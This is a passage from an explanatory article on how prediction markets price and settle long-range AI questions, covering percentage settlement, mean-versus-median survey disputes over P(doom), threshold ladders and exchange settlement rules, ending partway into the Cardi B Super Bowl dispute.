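# Prediction markets on long-range AI questions: conditions, percentage settlement and subjective criteria

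## Background: shares, prices and settlement

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade shares in the answer to a question about the future. In the simplest kind, the question is yes-or-no, such as whether a named party will win the next election. Traders buy YES shares if they expect a yes and NO shares if they expect a no. Once the answer is known, the shares that match it pay out and the others are worthless.

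The best-known prediction markets are on elections and sport, where the result is usually known by a set date. A smaller group covers questions about artificial intelligence years from now, which nobody can answer until AI reaches a specified level. One example is how dangerous experts will think AI is at that point. These markets use the same kind of shares and prices as election markets, but it is much less certain when they will end, who will decide the outcome and on what grounds.

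### Shares, and why a pair is worth 1

A YES share pays 1 unit if the market settles YES and nothing if it settles NO. A NO share does the reverse. The unit is a dollar on Polymarket, a real-money site, and one mana (written M1) on Manifold, which uses play money. Exactly one of the two shares will pay, so holding one of each guarantees 1 unit, and the pair is worth that much from the start.

On Polymarket, a dollar of collateral creates one YES share and one NO share, and traders' offers set the opening price. If one trader offers $0.60 for YES and another offers $0.40 for NO, the offers add up to a dollar, so the system matches them and gives each trader the share they wanted. Traders then keep the two prices in line. If YES cost $0.30 and NO cost $0.65, anyone could buy both for $0.95 and be sure of getting $1 back. If buyers were paying $0.30 for YES and $0.75 for NO, anyone could create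 a pair for $1 and sell it for $1.05. A YES price of $0.30 therefore implies a NO price of about $0.70, give or take fees.

Manifold adds an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of YES and NO shares and trades with anyone when no other user's offer fits. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, an older help page, describes how it works. Each mana that a trader bets creates one YES and one NO share. The trader receives some of these shares, and the rest go into the pool in the proportion that keeps a weighted geometric mean of the pool's YES and NO holdings constant.

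One person with a little mana can shift the displayed percentage a good deal in a market with a small pool. For example, a pool of 100 YES and 100 NO shares with equal weights has a price of 0.50, and its two holdings multiply to 10,000. If someone bets M10 on YES, the pool first grows to 110 of each. The trader then receives about 19.1 YES shares, leaving 90.9, so that the holdings again multiply to 10,000. The trader has paid about 0.52 a share, and the price has risen to about 0.55. The same bet in a pool ten times as large would raise the price only to 0.505.

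### Why a price of 0.30 reads as 30%

Suppose YES trades at 0.30 and a trader puts the chance at 40%. The trader expects a YES share to pay 0.40 on average, a gain of 0.10, so they buy, which pushes the price up. Another trader, who puts the chance at 20%, values a NO share at 0.80 and buys it for 0.70, which pushes the YES price down. A trader with belief q expects to gain q − p on each YES share bought at price p, and has a reason to trade unless p equals q. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that if a share in tomorrow's sunrise cost $0.20, anyone could quintuple their money overnight, and the rush to do so would correct the price.

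That argument covers one trader at a time. A real market contains many who disagree, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out what the price measures then. In their basic model each trader has wealth y and belief q, and values money logarithmically, so that each further dollar matters a little less. Such a trader wants to hold this many YES shares:

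x = y(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

The number is positive when the trader thinks the event is more likely than the price implies, and negative (the trader sells YES or buys NO) when the trader thinks it is less likely. Buying and selling balance when y(q − p) sums to zero across all traders. The price is then the traders' average belief, weighted by wealth. Three equally rich traders with beliefs of 10%, 20% and 60% produce a price of 0.30, although none of them thinks the chance is 30%. The average includes only people who chose to trade, and *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that traders on political markets differ widely from voters at large.

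The economist Charles Manski had objected to reading prices this way. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2006) considers traders who are indifferent to risk and therefore stake everything they have whenever the price differs from their belief. At a price of 0.30, a unit of money buys 3.33 YES shares but only 1.43 NO shares, so the market balances when 30% of the money is on YES. The price therefore depends on how the money is divided and reveals very little about how strongly traders hold their beliefs. The average belief can range from about 9%, if NO buyers are certain of NO and YES buyers put the probability barely above 30%, to about 51%, if NO buyers put it barely below 30% and YES buyers are certain of YES, with the price at the midpoint of that range.

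Wolfers and Zitzewitz reply mainly that few people bet their entire wealth on one question. They found that when traders are ordinarily cautious about risk and their beliefs are moderately spread, the price is usually within about a percentage point of the average belief. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a share in George W. Bush's re-election cost $0.55, and polls found that about 62% of people expected him to win. Under every set of assumptions they tried, the average belief was close to 55%. The gap between price and average belief widens as beliefs spread out and as the price nears 0 or 1, so a price of 0.02 on a remote catastrophe calls for more care than a price of 0.50 on an election.

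According to *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), a price can equal a probability exactly only if traders are indifferent to risk and start from common assumptions, and the market is competitive, charges no fees and has enough money in it. Actual prices also reflect fees, thin trading and out-of-date offers. When the best offer to buy YES is $0.34 and the best offer to sell is $0.40, Polymarket displays the midpoint, 37%, although nobody can currently trade at that price. Alexander makes an exception for events many years off, because a trader can often earn more elsewhere than by correcting a small error and waiting.

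Calibration is the practical test of whether a price can be read as a probability. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) defines a market as calibrated if contracts trading at price p settle YES with frequency p, so three in ten contracts trading at 0.30 should settle YES. Sports contracts on the real-money exchange Kalshi were roughly calibrated midway through their trading period but were not in their final minutes. In a plain yes-or-no market, a price of 0.30 can therefore fairly be read as "about 30%".

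### The platforms

Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold in December 2021. New users receive 1,000 mana (M1,000), the site's currency, for free. Users cannot turn mana into cash, and a real-money version of the site ended in March 2025. Anyone may create a market on almost any question, and the creator normally settles it, though moderators can overturn the result in exceptional circumstances. Creators may use their own judgement, and Manifold gives "Will I enjoy participating in the Metaverse in 2023?" as an example of a permissible question.

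Metaculus, which the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started, has no shares and does not call itself a prediction market. Forecasters enter probabilities, and the site publishes a median that gives more weight to recent entries. Once administrators settle a question, each forecaster receives a score. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* begins with a naive rule under which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to the correct answer. A forecaster who believes 80% would average 0.68 by entering 80% and 0.80 by entering 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under a "proper" scoring rule, forecasters do best on average by entering the probability they believe.

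People trade with real money on Kalshi and Polymarket. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) put the two platforms' combined trading on that year's US elections at $2.7 billion. Kalshi operates under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator. Its staff settle each contract from a source that the contract's rules name in advance, such as a government release. Kalshi asks people who suggest new markets to choose a clear, objective event. Polymarket records trades on a blockchain. On many of its markets, a user proposes the answer and puts up a bond, and others have a limited time to dispute the answer.

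### What the resolver decides, and when

The resolver is the person, group or system that compares the question's rules with what happened and decides the answer. That decision is the settlement, which most sites call "resolution". Shares pay out according to the decision, so a careful trader forecasts how the resolver will decide as well as what will happen.

A yes-or-no market can settle at a percentage instead of YES or NO, so that each share pays part of a unit. Manifold calls this PARTIAL (formerly MKT) and advises creators to use it only with good justification. Kalshi also sometimes pays amounts between $0 and $1. Under its 2024 rule changes, the exchange sets a fair division between the two sides when missing data leave the outcome undetermined. A site can also void a market ("N/A") and reverse the trades. Metaculus does not score questions it labels "Ambiguous", when the facts remain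 unclear, or "Annulled", when an assumption behind the question has failed.

Closing a market stops trading but does not settle it. While a Manifold market is closed but unsettled, nobody can bet or sell a position, but the creator can reopen it with a later closing date. Kalshi's *What is the market life cycle* divides the process into closure, determination (when Kalshi decides who has won) and payment of winners. Kalshi's *Market FAQs* warn that a market may stay open after the event while the exchange waits for official figures, so an open market is not evidence that the event has yet to happen.

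Kalshi often settles a market about three hours after the outcome is known, but a market on advanced AI could wait years between closing and settlement. Suppose a market on what experts will think once AI reaches human level closes at the end of 2030, before AI has reached that level. Unless the rules set a deadline, the market can't be settled yet, and holders can't sell their shares until the creator extends the closing date, as Manifold advises in such cases. Some creators choose a closing date far later than they expect to need. For example, a Manifold market on the site's next change of business model closes in 2100.

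### AGI, ASI and P(doom)

Three terms recur in these questions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that outperforms all humans at that work. P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. People who quote a P(doom) do not always mean the same event, and their figures range from well under 1% to above 99%.

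None of these terms has an agreed definition. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that many definitions of AGI come from the companies building the systems, which makes agreement less likely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects several definitions from the forecasting literature. One requires AI to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person would, and another requires measurable effects on the whole economy. The review attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differences in what people mean by the term. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) discusses a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that takes the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as the standard.

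AI systems have become more capable, but people still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. In 2026 the consultancy Forrester announced in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that OpenAI's Astra met the definition of AGI that Forrester had published 13 months earlier. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, called current AI impressively general "but not yet AGI". Two markets on whether AGI would arrive by the end of 2026 could therefore settle in opposite directions without either resolver making a mistake.

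### What makes the long-range questions hard

Some questions are hard to settle because they depend on a condition. The question "If AGI arrives before 2035, will the US government own a leading AI company a year later?" has no answer if AGI does not arrive in time, and the usual remedy is to void the market. Ordinary questions can also be conditional. Under its rules, one user's market on whether Manifold's next valuation will exceed $20 million resolves N/A if the company announces no funding by the end of 2026.

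Other questions can't be answered yes or no. The answer to "What chance of human extinction from AI will researchers give in a 2035 survey?" might be 12%, and a creator can run the question as a yes-or-no market and settle it at 12%. A price of 0.30 on that market does not mean a 30% chance of YES.

"Will the arrival of AGI have gone well for humanity?" has subjective criteria, meaning that competent people could apply the rules to the same facts and reach different answers. The market on Manifold's business model also has subjective criteria, though its question is smaller. Its creator counts "any change that integrally changes how I would use Manifold", promises not to bet, and leaves edge cases to a poll.

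One question can combine a condition, percentage settlement and subjective criteria. For example, "Once AGI exists, what will experts' P(doom) be?" cannot settle until someone declares that AGI exists. Its answer is a percentage, and someone has to decide who counts as an expert and what counts as doom.

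## How shares pay when the answer is a percentage

A market that settles at a percentage has the same YES and NO shares as a yes-or-no market, and only the payout differs. If the resolver settles at a value r between 0 and 1, each YES share pays r and each NO share pays 1 − r. In Manifold's example, a market settles at 30%, so a trader with 100 YES shares receives M30 and a trader with 100 NO shares receives M70. A YES share and a NO share together still pay M1, so the site can keep creating them in pairs.

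When a market settles at r, a YES share bought at price p pays r, for a profit of r − p. A NO share costs 1 − p and pays 1 − r, for a profit of p − r, so one side gains exactly what the other loses. Ordinary YES and NO settlements are the cases r = 1 and r = 0. At any value in between, both sides receive a payout. For example, a trader who buys YES at 0.40 receives either 1 or nothing per share in a yes-or-no settlement, but receives 0.35 and loses only 0.05 if the market settles at 35%. The arithmetic is the same when a creator picks a percentage because a yes-or-no outcome is unclear.

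### From a stake to a payout

Manifold's *Maniswap*, a description of the site's market maker, begins with a simple rule from the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap. If the pool holds y YES shares and n NO shares, the program keeps their product, k, constant. The price of YES is then

P = n / (y + n)

so YES gets dearer as the pool runs short of YES shares. In Manifold's example the pool starts with 3 YES and 2 NO, which makes the price 2/5, or 40%. A stake of $1 on YES buys 2 shares and raises the price to 3/5, or 60%.

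In general, a stake of m on YES buys this many shares:

s = y + m − k / (n + m)

In the previous section's example, M10 on YES bought about 19.1 shares from a pool of 100 YES and 100 NO. What those shares pay depends on r. Leaving fees aside:

| Market settles at | 19.1 YES shares pay | Profit or loss on M10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | M5.73 | −M4.27 |
| 60% | M11.45 | +M1.45 |
| 100% (YES) | M19.09 | +M9.09 |

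The trader breaks even if the market settles at 52.4%, the average price paid per share. Someone who saw a price of 50% and expected a settlement of 51% would therefore have been wrong to stake M10, because the bet pushed the average price above 51%. A stake of M1 would have made a very small profit.

### The price as an expected value

Nobody knows r before settlement, so a trader has to use its expected value, which is the average of the possible settlements, each weighted by its probability. The expected profit on a YES share is that average minus the price, so trading pulls the price towards traders' expected value of r. The previous section's cautions about wealth, risk and differing beliefs still apply. If the rules allow the market to be void, the average covers only the cases in which it settles.

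In a yes-or-no market r can only be 1 or 0, so its expected value is the probability of YES. With percentage settlement, a price of 0.40 may not reflect a 40% chance of anything. If everyone is certain that a market will settle at 40%, a YES share is worth 0.40. If a coin flip will decide whether it settles at 0% or 80%, a YES share is worth half of 0.80, which is also 0.40. On a question about how much risk researchers will see in AI, that price could come from traders who are sure researchers will say 40%, or from traders who think researchers will either dismiss the danger or be badly alarmed.

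*Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes a way to tell such cases apart by trading a second contract that pays the square of the result. If the result is certain to be 40%, the second contract is worth 0.16. If a coin flip decides between 0% and 80%, it is worth half of 0.64, or 0.32. Subtracting the square of the first contract's price from the second contract's price and taking the square root gives the standard deviation, a measure of how uncertain the traders are. This is 0 when the result is certain and 0.40 with the coin flip.

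### Vote-share contracts

Economists use the term "index contract" for a contract that pays in proportion to a number. Election markets offered them decades before Manifold existed. The University of Iowa runs a small real-money exchange, the Iowa Electronic Markets, for teaching and research. Its first contract, in 1988, paid 2.5 cents for each percentage point of the presidential vote that a candidate won. By the *1996 Presidential Election Vote-Share Market*, the rate was one cent per point, so a contract on a candidate who won 32.4% of the combined Democratic and Republican vote would pay 32.4 cents. A full set of contracts cost $1 and paid $1, since the vote shares had to add up to 100%.

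The Iowa Electronic Markets ran two markets on the vote in the 2024 U.S. presidential election. Contracts in the *2024 U.S. Presidential Vote Share Market* paid $1 times a party's share of the two-party vote. Contracts in the winner-takes-all market paid $1 if the party got more votes than its rival and nothing if it did not. According to Gruca and Rietz (2025), in *Iowa Electronic Markets*, the Democratic contract cost $0.545 in the vote-share market on September 29, 2024, and $0.857 in the winner-takes-all market. These prices are compatible because traders expected the Democrat to get 54.5% of the two-party vote and put the chance of finishing ahead at 85.7%. Reading $0.545 as a probability would make a strong favourite look like a near toss-up.

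By the Council on Foreign Relations' totals, Kamala Harris won 74,999,166 votes and Donald Trump 77,284,118, which gives Harris 49.2% of the two-party vote. A vote-share contract bought on September 29 therefore paid about $0.49. The forecast was wrong by about five percentage points, so the buyer lost roughly five cents. Someone who bought a winner-takes-all contract on Harris the same day lost the full $0.857.

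### Mean, median and Leo Gao's market

Anyone can look up a vote share, but the creator of a market on "what AI researchers think" has to say how the researchers' answers will be combined into one number. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of respondents, while the median is the middle answer when they are sorted. If five researchers put P(doom) at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median is 5% and the mean is 20%.

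If a market settles at the researchers' median, its price estimates traders' expected value for that median, not the researchers' mean.

Real surveys of P(doom) tend to be lopsided like the five-person example, with many low answers and a few very high ones. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction was 14% and the median was 5%. A larger survey from 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025), had a mean of 9% and a median of 5%. The mean fell by more than a third between the two surveys, while the median did not change.

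The AI researcher Leo Gao promised to settle Manifold's *What will be the average P(doom) of AI researchers in 2025?* at the mean percentage from all sound 2025 surveys, weighted by sample size. The surveys had to ask specifically about extinction caused by AI. If no survey qualified, the market would be void, although Gao said he might question people at a conference to avoid that.

Those rules called for a mean when combining several surveys, but didn't specify which figure to take from each one. The description gave the current number as "around 5-10%", which was a median. By April 2025, when the Manifold market was at 20%, a commenter had asked "Average or median?" Gao did not rule on it until January 2026, after he had run his own survey at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The 21 respondents gave a mean of 18.7% and a median of 10%. Gao chose the mean because he thought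 a weighted mean of medians would be an odd thing to calculate.

The ruling made a large difference to traders' payouts. The table shows 100 YES shares bought at 0.19 each and 100 NO shares bought at 0.81 each, ignoring fees and any effect of the purchases on the price.

| Position | Cost | Pays if the mean counts (18.7%) | Pays if the median counts (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 YES | M19 | M18.70 (loss of M0.30) | M10 (loss of M9) |
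| 100 NO | M81 | M81.30 (gain of M0.30) | M90 (gain of M9) |

Both sides roughly break even under Gao's reading, but YES holders lose nearly half their stake under the other. If the survey figures had come out before the ruling, a trader who thought the two readings equally likely would have valued YES at about 0.14, midway between the two possible payouts.

On February 7, 2026, the market was still unsettled, at 19%. Gao had said in January that he would settle it from his own survey, which would mean 18.7%, unless someone brought him another survey within a few weeks.

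A mean of 21 answers is also sensitive to a single answer. If one respondent had said 90% instead of 10%, the mean would have risen by 3.8 percentage points. In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, the same change would have moved the mean by about 0.03 points. One extreme answer usually moves the median of a small sample much less, which is a reason to prefer the median if the creator expects only a small survey.

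Even when a creator specifies the median, traders may offer a mean instead. On Manifold's *ML researchers' median probability of existential risk from AI*, a commenter reported a result of 32% from an informal poll of 58 people from an AI safety channel at the 2023 NeurIPS conference. The commenter had averaged the midpoints of the ranges respondents picked, such as 0–20%. About half of them had picked the lowest range, so the median was near 20%. The commenter also warned that safety researchers who answer such polls are not typical of the field, and that 10% was probably too high an estimate for everyone in the lowest range.

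### A ladder of thresholds

A creator can avoid percentage settlement by asking yes-or-no questions about whether the number is above given levels. Manifold's *What will be the median p(doom) of AI researchers after AGI is reached?* does this with five thresholds. It defines AGI as AI that is better at AI research than the average human AI researcher working without AI, and doom as human extinction or something similarly bad. Every true answer settles YES, so if the median were 12%, shares in "Above 5%" and "Above 10%" would pay M1 each and the other three would pay nothing.

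In April 2026 the prices were 84% for "Above 5%", 69% for "Above 10%", 25% for "Above 20%", 8% for "Above 50%" and 5% for "Above 80%". Each of these is a probability in the ordinary sense, and subtracting one from the next gives the chance that the median falls between two thresholds:

| Researchers' median P(doom) | Calculation | Implied chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or less | 100 − 84 | 16% |
| Above 5%, up to 10% | 84 − 69 | 15% |
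| Above 10%, up to 20% | 69 − 25 | 44% |
| Above 20%, up to 50% | 25 − 8 | 17% |
| Above 50%, up to 80% | 8 − 5 | 3% |
| Above 80% | 5 | 5% |

The prices imply that the chance of a result above 10% is more than half and the chance of a result above 20% is less than half, so the median forecast is between 10% and 20%.

The prices also limit what the expected value can be. For the lowest possible figure, put every result at the bottom of its range:

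(0.16 × 0) + (0.15 × 5) + (0.44 × 10) + (0.17 × 20) + (0.03 × 50) + (0.05 × 80) ≈ 14

Putting every result at the top of its range gives 27. If the same traders priced the question as a single percentage market, YES should cost between about 0.14 and 0.27. Narrowing that range would require more thresholds, but the ladder already shows details that a single price would hide, such as the 5% chance that researchers end up above 80%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that a large enough family of thresholds reveals almost the whole distribution. A ladder would also distinguish between the two cases described earlier that share a price of 0.40. A share in "Above 50%" would be worthless if everyone were sure of 40%, and worth 0.50 if a coin flip would decide between 0% and 80%.

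The answers on a ladder trade independently, so their prices can fall out of order. Suppose "Above 10%" cost 0.60 and "Above 20%" cost 0.65, even though the second can't be more likely than the first. A trader could buy YES on the first and NO on the second for 0.95. That pair pays at least 1 whatever happens, and 2 if the result lands between the thresholds. Traders seeking this sure profit normally keep the prices in order, but 0.05 is a weak incentive on a market like this one, which closes in 2101 and may not settle for decades.

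Another weakness of thresholds is that a tiny difference in the result can decide the whole payout. The user DismalScientist created Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) to ask whether the median in the next big survey of AI experts would be above 5%. The median was exactly 5% in both 2022 and 2023. Another 5% would settle the market NO, while 5.1% would settle it YES. With percentage settlement, the same difference would change the payout by a tenth of a cent on the dollar.

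A bot trading on that market argued that people choose 5% when they want a number that is small but not negligible. If so, exact ties are likely, because both survey respondents and the creators who pick thresholds like round numbers. The bot also noted that another question in the same surveys, about humans losing control of AI, had a median of 10% each time, which is exactly the second step of the ladder above. A threshold of 7% or 12% would make a tie less likely.

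### What each design costs in liquidity

A ladder needs more money than a single market to work equally well, because each threshold has to attract its own traders. Suppose a creator has enough mana for a pool of 1,000 YES and 1,000 NO shares. In a single market at 50%, a bet of M50 on YES moves the price to 52.4%. If the creator divides the pool equally among five thresholds, the same bet on one of them moves its price from 50% to 61%.

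Such prices can be based on very little trading. In March 2025, when traders had exchanged only M602 of play money in the market on researchers' median P(doom) after AGI, Manifold had "Above 20%" at 60%, which put the midpoint of the forecast between 20% and 50%. By April the total was M1,073 and the same answer was at 25%. Trades worth less than half of what a new user gets for free had halved the apparent forecast. A year later the total was still only about M1,100, from 17 traders. The April 2026 prices therefore mostly date from April 2025, and the calculations above describe the views of very few people.

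A single market with percentage settlement keeps the money in one place but gives traders less reason to trade. A commenter on the market about machine-learning researchers' median argued that if the realistic range is 5% to 35%, traders can win little for the mana they commit. At a price of 0.20, a NO share costs 0.80 and would pay between 0.65 and 0.95 within that range. The trader can gain at most 0.15, and most of the stake is tied up until settlement without being at risk. A yes-or-no share in "above 20%" at 0.50 would double the money of whichever side was right. The commenter suggested over/under questions or a choice of ranges.

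Trading on the 2024 US election fits that complaint. By September 29, traders had exchanged 3,772 contracts in Iowa's vote-share market and 41,971 in its winner-takes-all market. Gruca and Rietz report that because the vote-share market was thinly traded, one trader's unusually high bids disturbed it in late August, and the last recorded prices stayed out of date for some time after the bids and offers had recovered. They also combined the two markets to estimate a full distribution of possible results, which gave the Democrat a mean vote share of 53.5% instead of 54.5% and an 87% chance of winning. A creator on Manifold could do something similar by pairing a percentage market with one or two thresholds, which would cost less than a long ladder of them.

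Another remedy is to narrow the range. Manifold's *Types of markets*, an older guide, explains that a numeric market is really a yes-or-no market, with the top of the range standing for YES and the bottom for NO. On a range from 5% to 35%, a result of 20% is halfway up, so a YES share pays 0.50. The whole stake is now at risk, and traders can win or lose much more on the same difference of opinion. The estimate is also steadier, because a bet that moves the share price by 0.05 shifts the displayed answer by only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 5 points on a range of 0% to 100%. However, results outside the range have to count as its top or bottom. Traders who think 60% is possible can't express that in the price, and a creator who guesses the range badly will have a market stuck at one end.

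### Splitting the payout among several answers

The commenter also suggested offering ranges to choose from, which would make the question a multiple-choice market. Manifold's *FAQ* describes two kinds. In one, the answers are independent, as on the ladder, so any number of them can be true. In the other, the answers' prices add up to 100%, which suits ranges that don't overlap.

When answers add up to 100%, the creator can settle on one answer or split the winnings between several by percentage. Suppose the ranges are "10–20%" and "20–30%" and the survey result is exactly 20%. The creator might give each range half the winnings, so a share in either would pay 0.50. As with two answers, the price of an answer estimates the proportion of the payout it will receive. This estimate equals the probability that the answer is right only if traders expect a single winner.

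Manifold's early multiple-choice markets instead put all stakes into a common pool, which the holders of the winning answer divided among themselves. In one of the site's examples, the pool holds M500 and a trader owns 100 of the 500 shares in an answer. If that answer wins outright, the trader gets a fifth of the pool, M100. If the creator resolves the market half to that answer and half to another, the trader gets M50. The payout shrank whenever other people later bought the same answer, so traders could not know when they bet what a share would pay. With fixed payouts, traders know how many shares they own, and the only unknown is r.

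A single list can contain both kinds of settlement. In Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, the user mr_mino collects dozens of independent predictions, nearly all of them yes-or-no, such as whether Anthropic will go public. One answer, "My P(doom) at EOY", settles at whatever percentage mr_mino believes at the end of 2026. The figure was 25% in December 2025. The site displays this answer's price in the same column and format as the others, and readers can tell only from the words "resolves to %" that it is a forecast of mr_mino's opinion rather than the chance of an event.

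## What a settlement percentage can stand for

Markets can settle at 75% for unrelated reasons. Some creators may have used the average answer from a survey. Others may have decided that a promise was three-quarters kept, or that an event had a 75% chance of having happened. Still others may have given up on the question and copied the market's last price. A YES share pays 0.75 in every case, but traders have to forecast different things.

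### A measured quantity

In Leo Gao's market on AI researchers, the percentage is a measurement of opinion, the mean answer to a survey. Traders forecast the figure the survey will produce, and anyone can check the settlement against the published result.

Besides disputes over which figure to use, such as the mean or the median, the main danger is that somebody interferes with the measurement. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines Polymarket contracts on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise over a few minutes or hours. Until August 6, 2026, Polymarket compared single readings of the price at the start and end, so a large enough trade on one exchange at the right moment could change a close result. It now compares prices averaged over a period, which reduces the effect of a brief price change.

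A survey has the same weakness if traders can answer it, because one extreme answer shifts the mean of a sample as small as Gao's. A respondent who held YES shares could raise each share's payout by nearly 0.04. In a yes-or-no market on whether the mean would exceed 20%, the same answer could change the resolution from NO to YES.

### The degree to which something happened

A settlement percentage can also stand for how fully an event happened. In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, an essay against voiding markets, Manifold user Daniel Reeves suggests that if an event partly happened, the creator can decide that "this counts as 75% YES" and settle at that figure. Suppose a market asks whether a company will release its new AI model to the public by June, and the company releases it only to paying customers in some countries. The facts are clear, but people can disagree about how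 much of a public release it was.

Traders then have to forecast both what the company will do and what scale the creator will use. One fair-minded creator might settle the market at 50% and another at 80%, and no further evidence would show which was right. A creator can reduce the problem by publishing the scale before trading starts.

Some outcomes are easier to divide. Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi shared the 2024 world blitz chess title, so half the payout could have gone to each player's backers. But according to *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), Polymarket's system allowed only one answer to be true. Polymarket still rules out splits in what it calls negative-risk markets, where one answer pays in full and the others pay nothing.

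### The resolver's probability that it happened

Sometimes the resolver cannot find out whether the event happened. This was a risk for Manifold's *Will Russia use chemical or biological weapons in 2022?*, because an apparent Russian attack might have been a false flag, staged by someone else to blame Russia. The creator, Gabrielle, promised in the comments to settle YES if reports widely blamed Russia with little doubt. In an ambiguous case, Gabrielle would either void the market or choose a reasonable percentage, such as 33% given a two-thirds chance of a false flag.

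That 33% would not mean that a third of an attack had taken place. Traders had to forecast whether there would be an attack, how clear the evidence would be and what Gabrielle would make of it. Suppose they put the chance of an undisputed Russian attack at 5% and the chance of a disputed one at 12%. If Gabrielle settled every disputed case at 33%, a YES share would be worth

0.05 + (0.12 × 0.33) ≈ 0.09

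If Russia is responsible in a third of such disputed cases, 9% is also the probability that Russia uses these weapons. The price can therefore still be read as the probability of the event, as long as the resolver's probabilities are sound. But if Gabrielle were inclined to blame Russia and settled disputed cases at 75%, the share would be worth 0.14, even though traders' expectations about the war had not changed.

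New evidence may also arrive after the market has settled. If investigators proved Russia's responsibility a year after a settlement at 33%, YES holders would already have received 0.33 instead of 1. Waiting would give a better answer but keep traders' mana locked up.

Another option is to ask many people. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions two designs that combine many reporters' answers into a fractional outcome, but leaves them out of its comparison because current markets settle yes or no. Such a fraction may differ from the probability the reporters have in mind. If 100 reporters all think an attack is 60% likely and each must answer yes or no, all 100 may answer yes. A market that settled at the share of yes answers would then pay 100%, not 60%.

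### The market's own price

A creator who has no answer can also settle at the current market price. Reeves gives the example of a market on whether someone will be happy with Apple's VR headset if they buy it. If they don't buy it, nobody will ever know, so the creator might settle at the market's estimate. Traders then have to forecast the price at settlement, which depends on what other traders do.

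Settling a market at its own price rewards anyone who can hold that price in place. In the earlier examples' pool of 100 YES and 100 NO shares, with the price at 50% and no fees, a trader who stakes M200 on NO receives about 267 NO shares and pushes the price down to 10%. If the market settles at that price, each NO share pays M0.90, so the trader receives M240 and makes a profit of M40. The trader needs no opinion about the headset, and could have made the same profit by staking M200 on YES and pushing the price up to 90%.

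The manipulator risks a loss if another trader reverses the price change. A second trader could return the price to 50% by spending about M67 on YES. If the market settled there, the second trader would gain about M67 and the first would lose the same amount. Whoever controls the price last wins, which favours traders who have plenty of mana or know exactly when settlement will happen.

Reeves doubts that the trick would work well in practice. A manipulator who drives the price to 1% risks that the creator will buy the headset anyway and like it, in which case the market settles YES and the manipulator loses heavily. The risk is greater if the creator has not promised to follow a particular threshold. The manipulator does not face this risk if everyone knows that the market will settle at its price. In that case, an average over several weeks would be safer than a single reading because the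 manipulator would have to hold off other traders for much longer, though even that might not cost much in a market with a dozen or so traders.

### Written rules on real-money exchanges

Real-money exchanges have written rules for questions without a usable answer. As of May 2026, Polymarket's *Resolution* page included an "Unknown/50-50" outcome, which pays $0.50 per share in the rare cases where neither answer applies. If the answer has yet to arrive, a "too early" response makes the system start again and pays nobody (Nechepurenko, 2026, *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*).

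An even split is simple and nobody can manipulate the figure, but it favors whoever holds the unlikely answer. A YES share bought at $0.05 would return ten times its cost, while a NO share bought at $0.95 would lose $0.45. Holders of the cheap share therefore have a strong reason to argue that the question has no answer. The possibility of a split also affects the price before settlement. If traders put the chance of YES at 2% and the chance of a 50-50 settlement at 6%, a YES share is worth 0.02 + 0.03, or $0.05. Someone who read that price as a 5% chance of YES would get 2.5 times the traders' actual estimate.

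Under Rule 6.3 of Kalshi's January 2025 rulebook, the exchange may pay the last traded price when it cannot determine the outcome. If the last trade was at $0.10 for YES and $0.90 for NO, those are the payouts. If there is no last price, or Kalshi considers that price unfair, a committee sets a "fair allocation" that traders cannot appeal. Some of Kalshi's sports contracts similarly settle at a "last fair price" if organisers cancel an entire season before the outcome is known.

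A last-price settlement avoids the windfall that an even split gives to the unlikely side, but the exchange has to choose which moment's price to use. In early 2026, Kalshi had a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of office by a given date. According to Breen's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*, the market had attracted about $21.7 million in trading when Kalshi halted it on February 28, after reports of Khamenei's death. Many traders expected it to settle YES, but Kalshi applied a clause in the market's rules and paid the last price before the death. It later reimbursed fees and net losses.

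It was clear that Khamenei had left office, but Kalshi did not want to pay out on a death, so it settled the market at a price from before the news of his death. The percentage therefore described traders' earlier forecast, not the outcome. Using the earlier price also prevented traders from raising the payout by buying after they heard the news.

### The Cardi B dispute

The rapper Cardi B appeared in Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show on February 8, 2026. She danced, but viewers could not tell whether she was singing or only mouthing the words. Kalshi and Polymarket both had markets on who would perform. Across all possible performers, people had wagered more than $47.3 million on Kalshi's market and more than $10 million on Polymarket's, according to Cohen's *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo* (2026). Front Office Sports' *Cardi B Is Cautionary Tale for Prediction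 Markets* (2026) put Cardi B's part of the Polymarket total at more than $5 million. Kalshi declined to give a figure for her part of its market.

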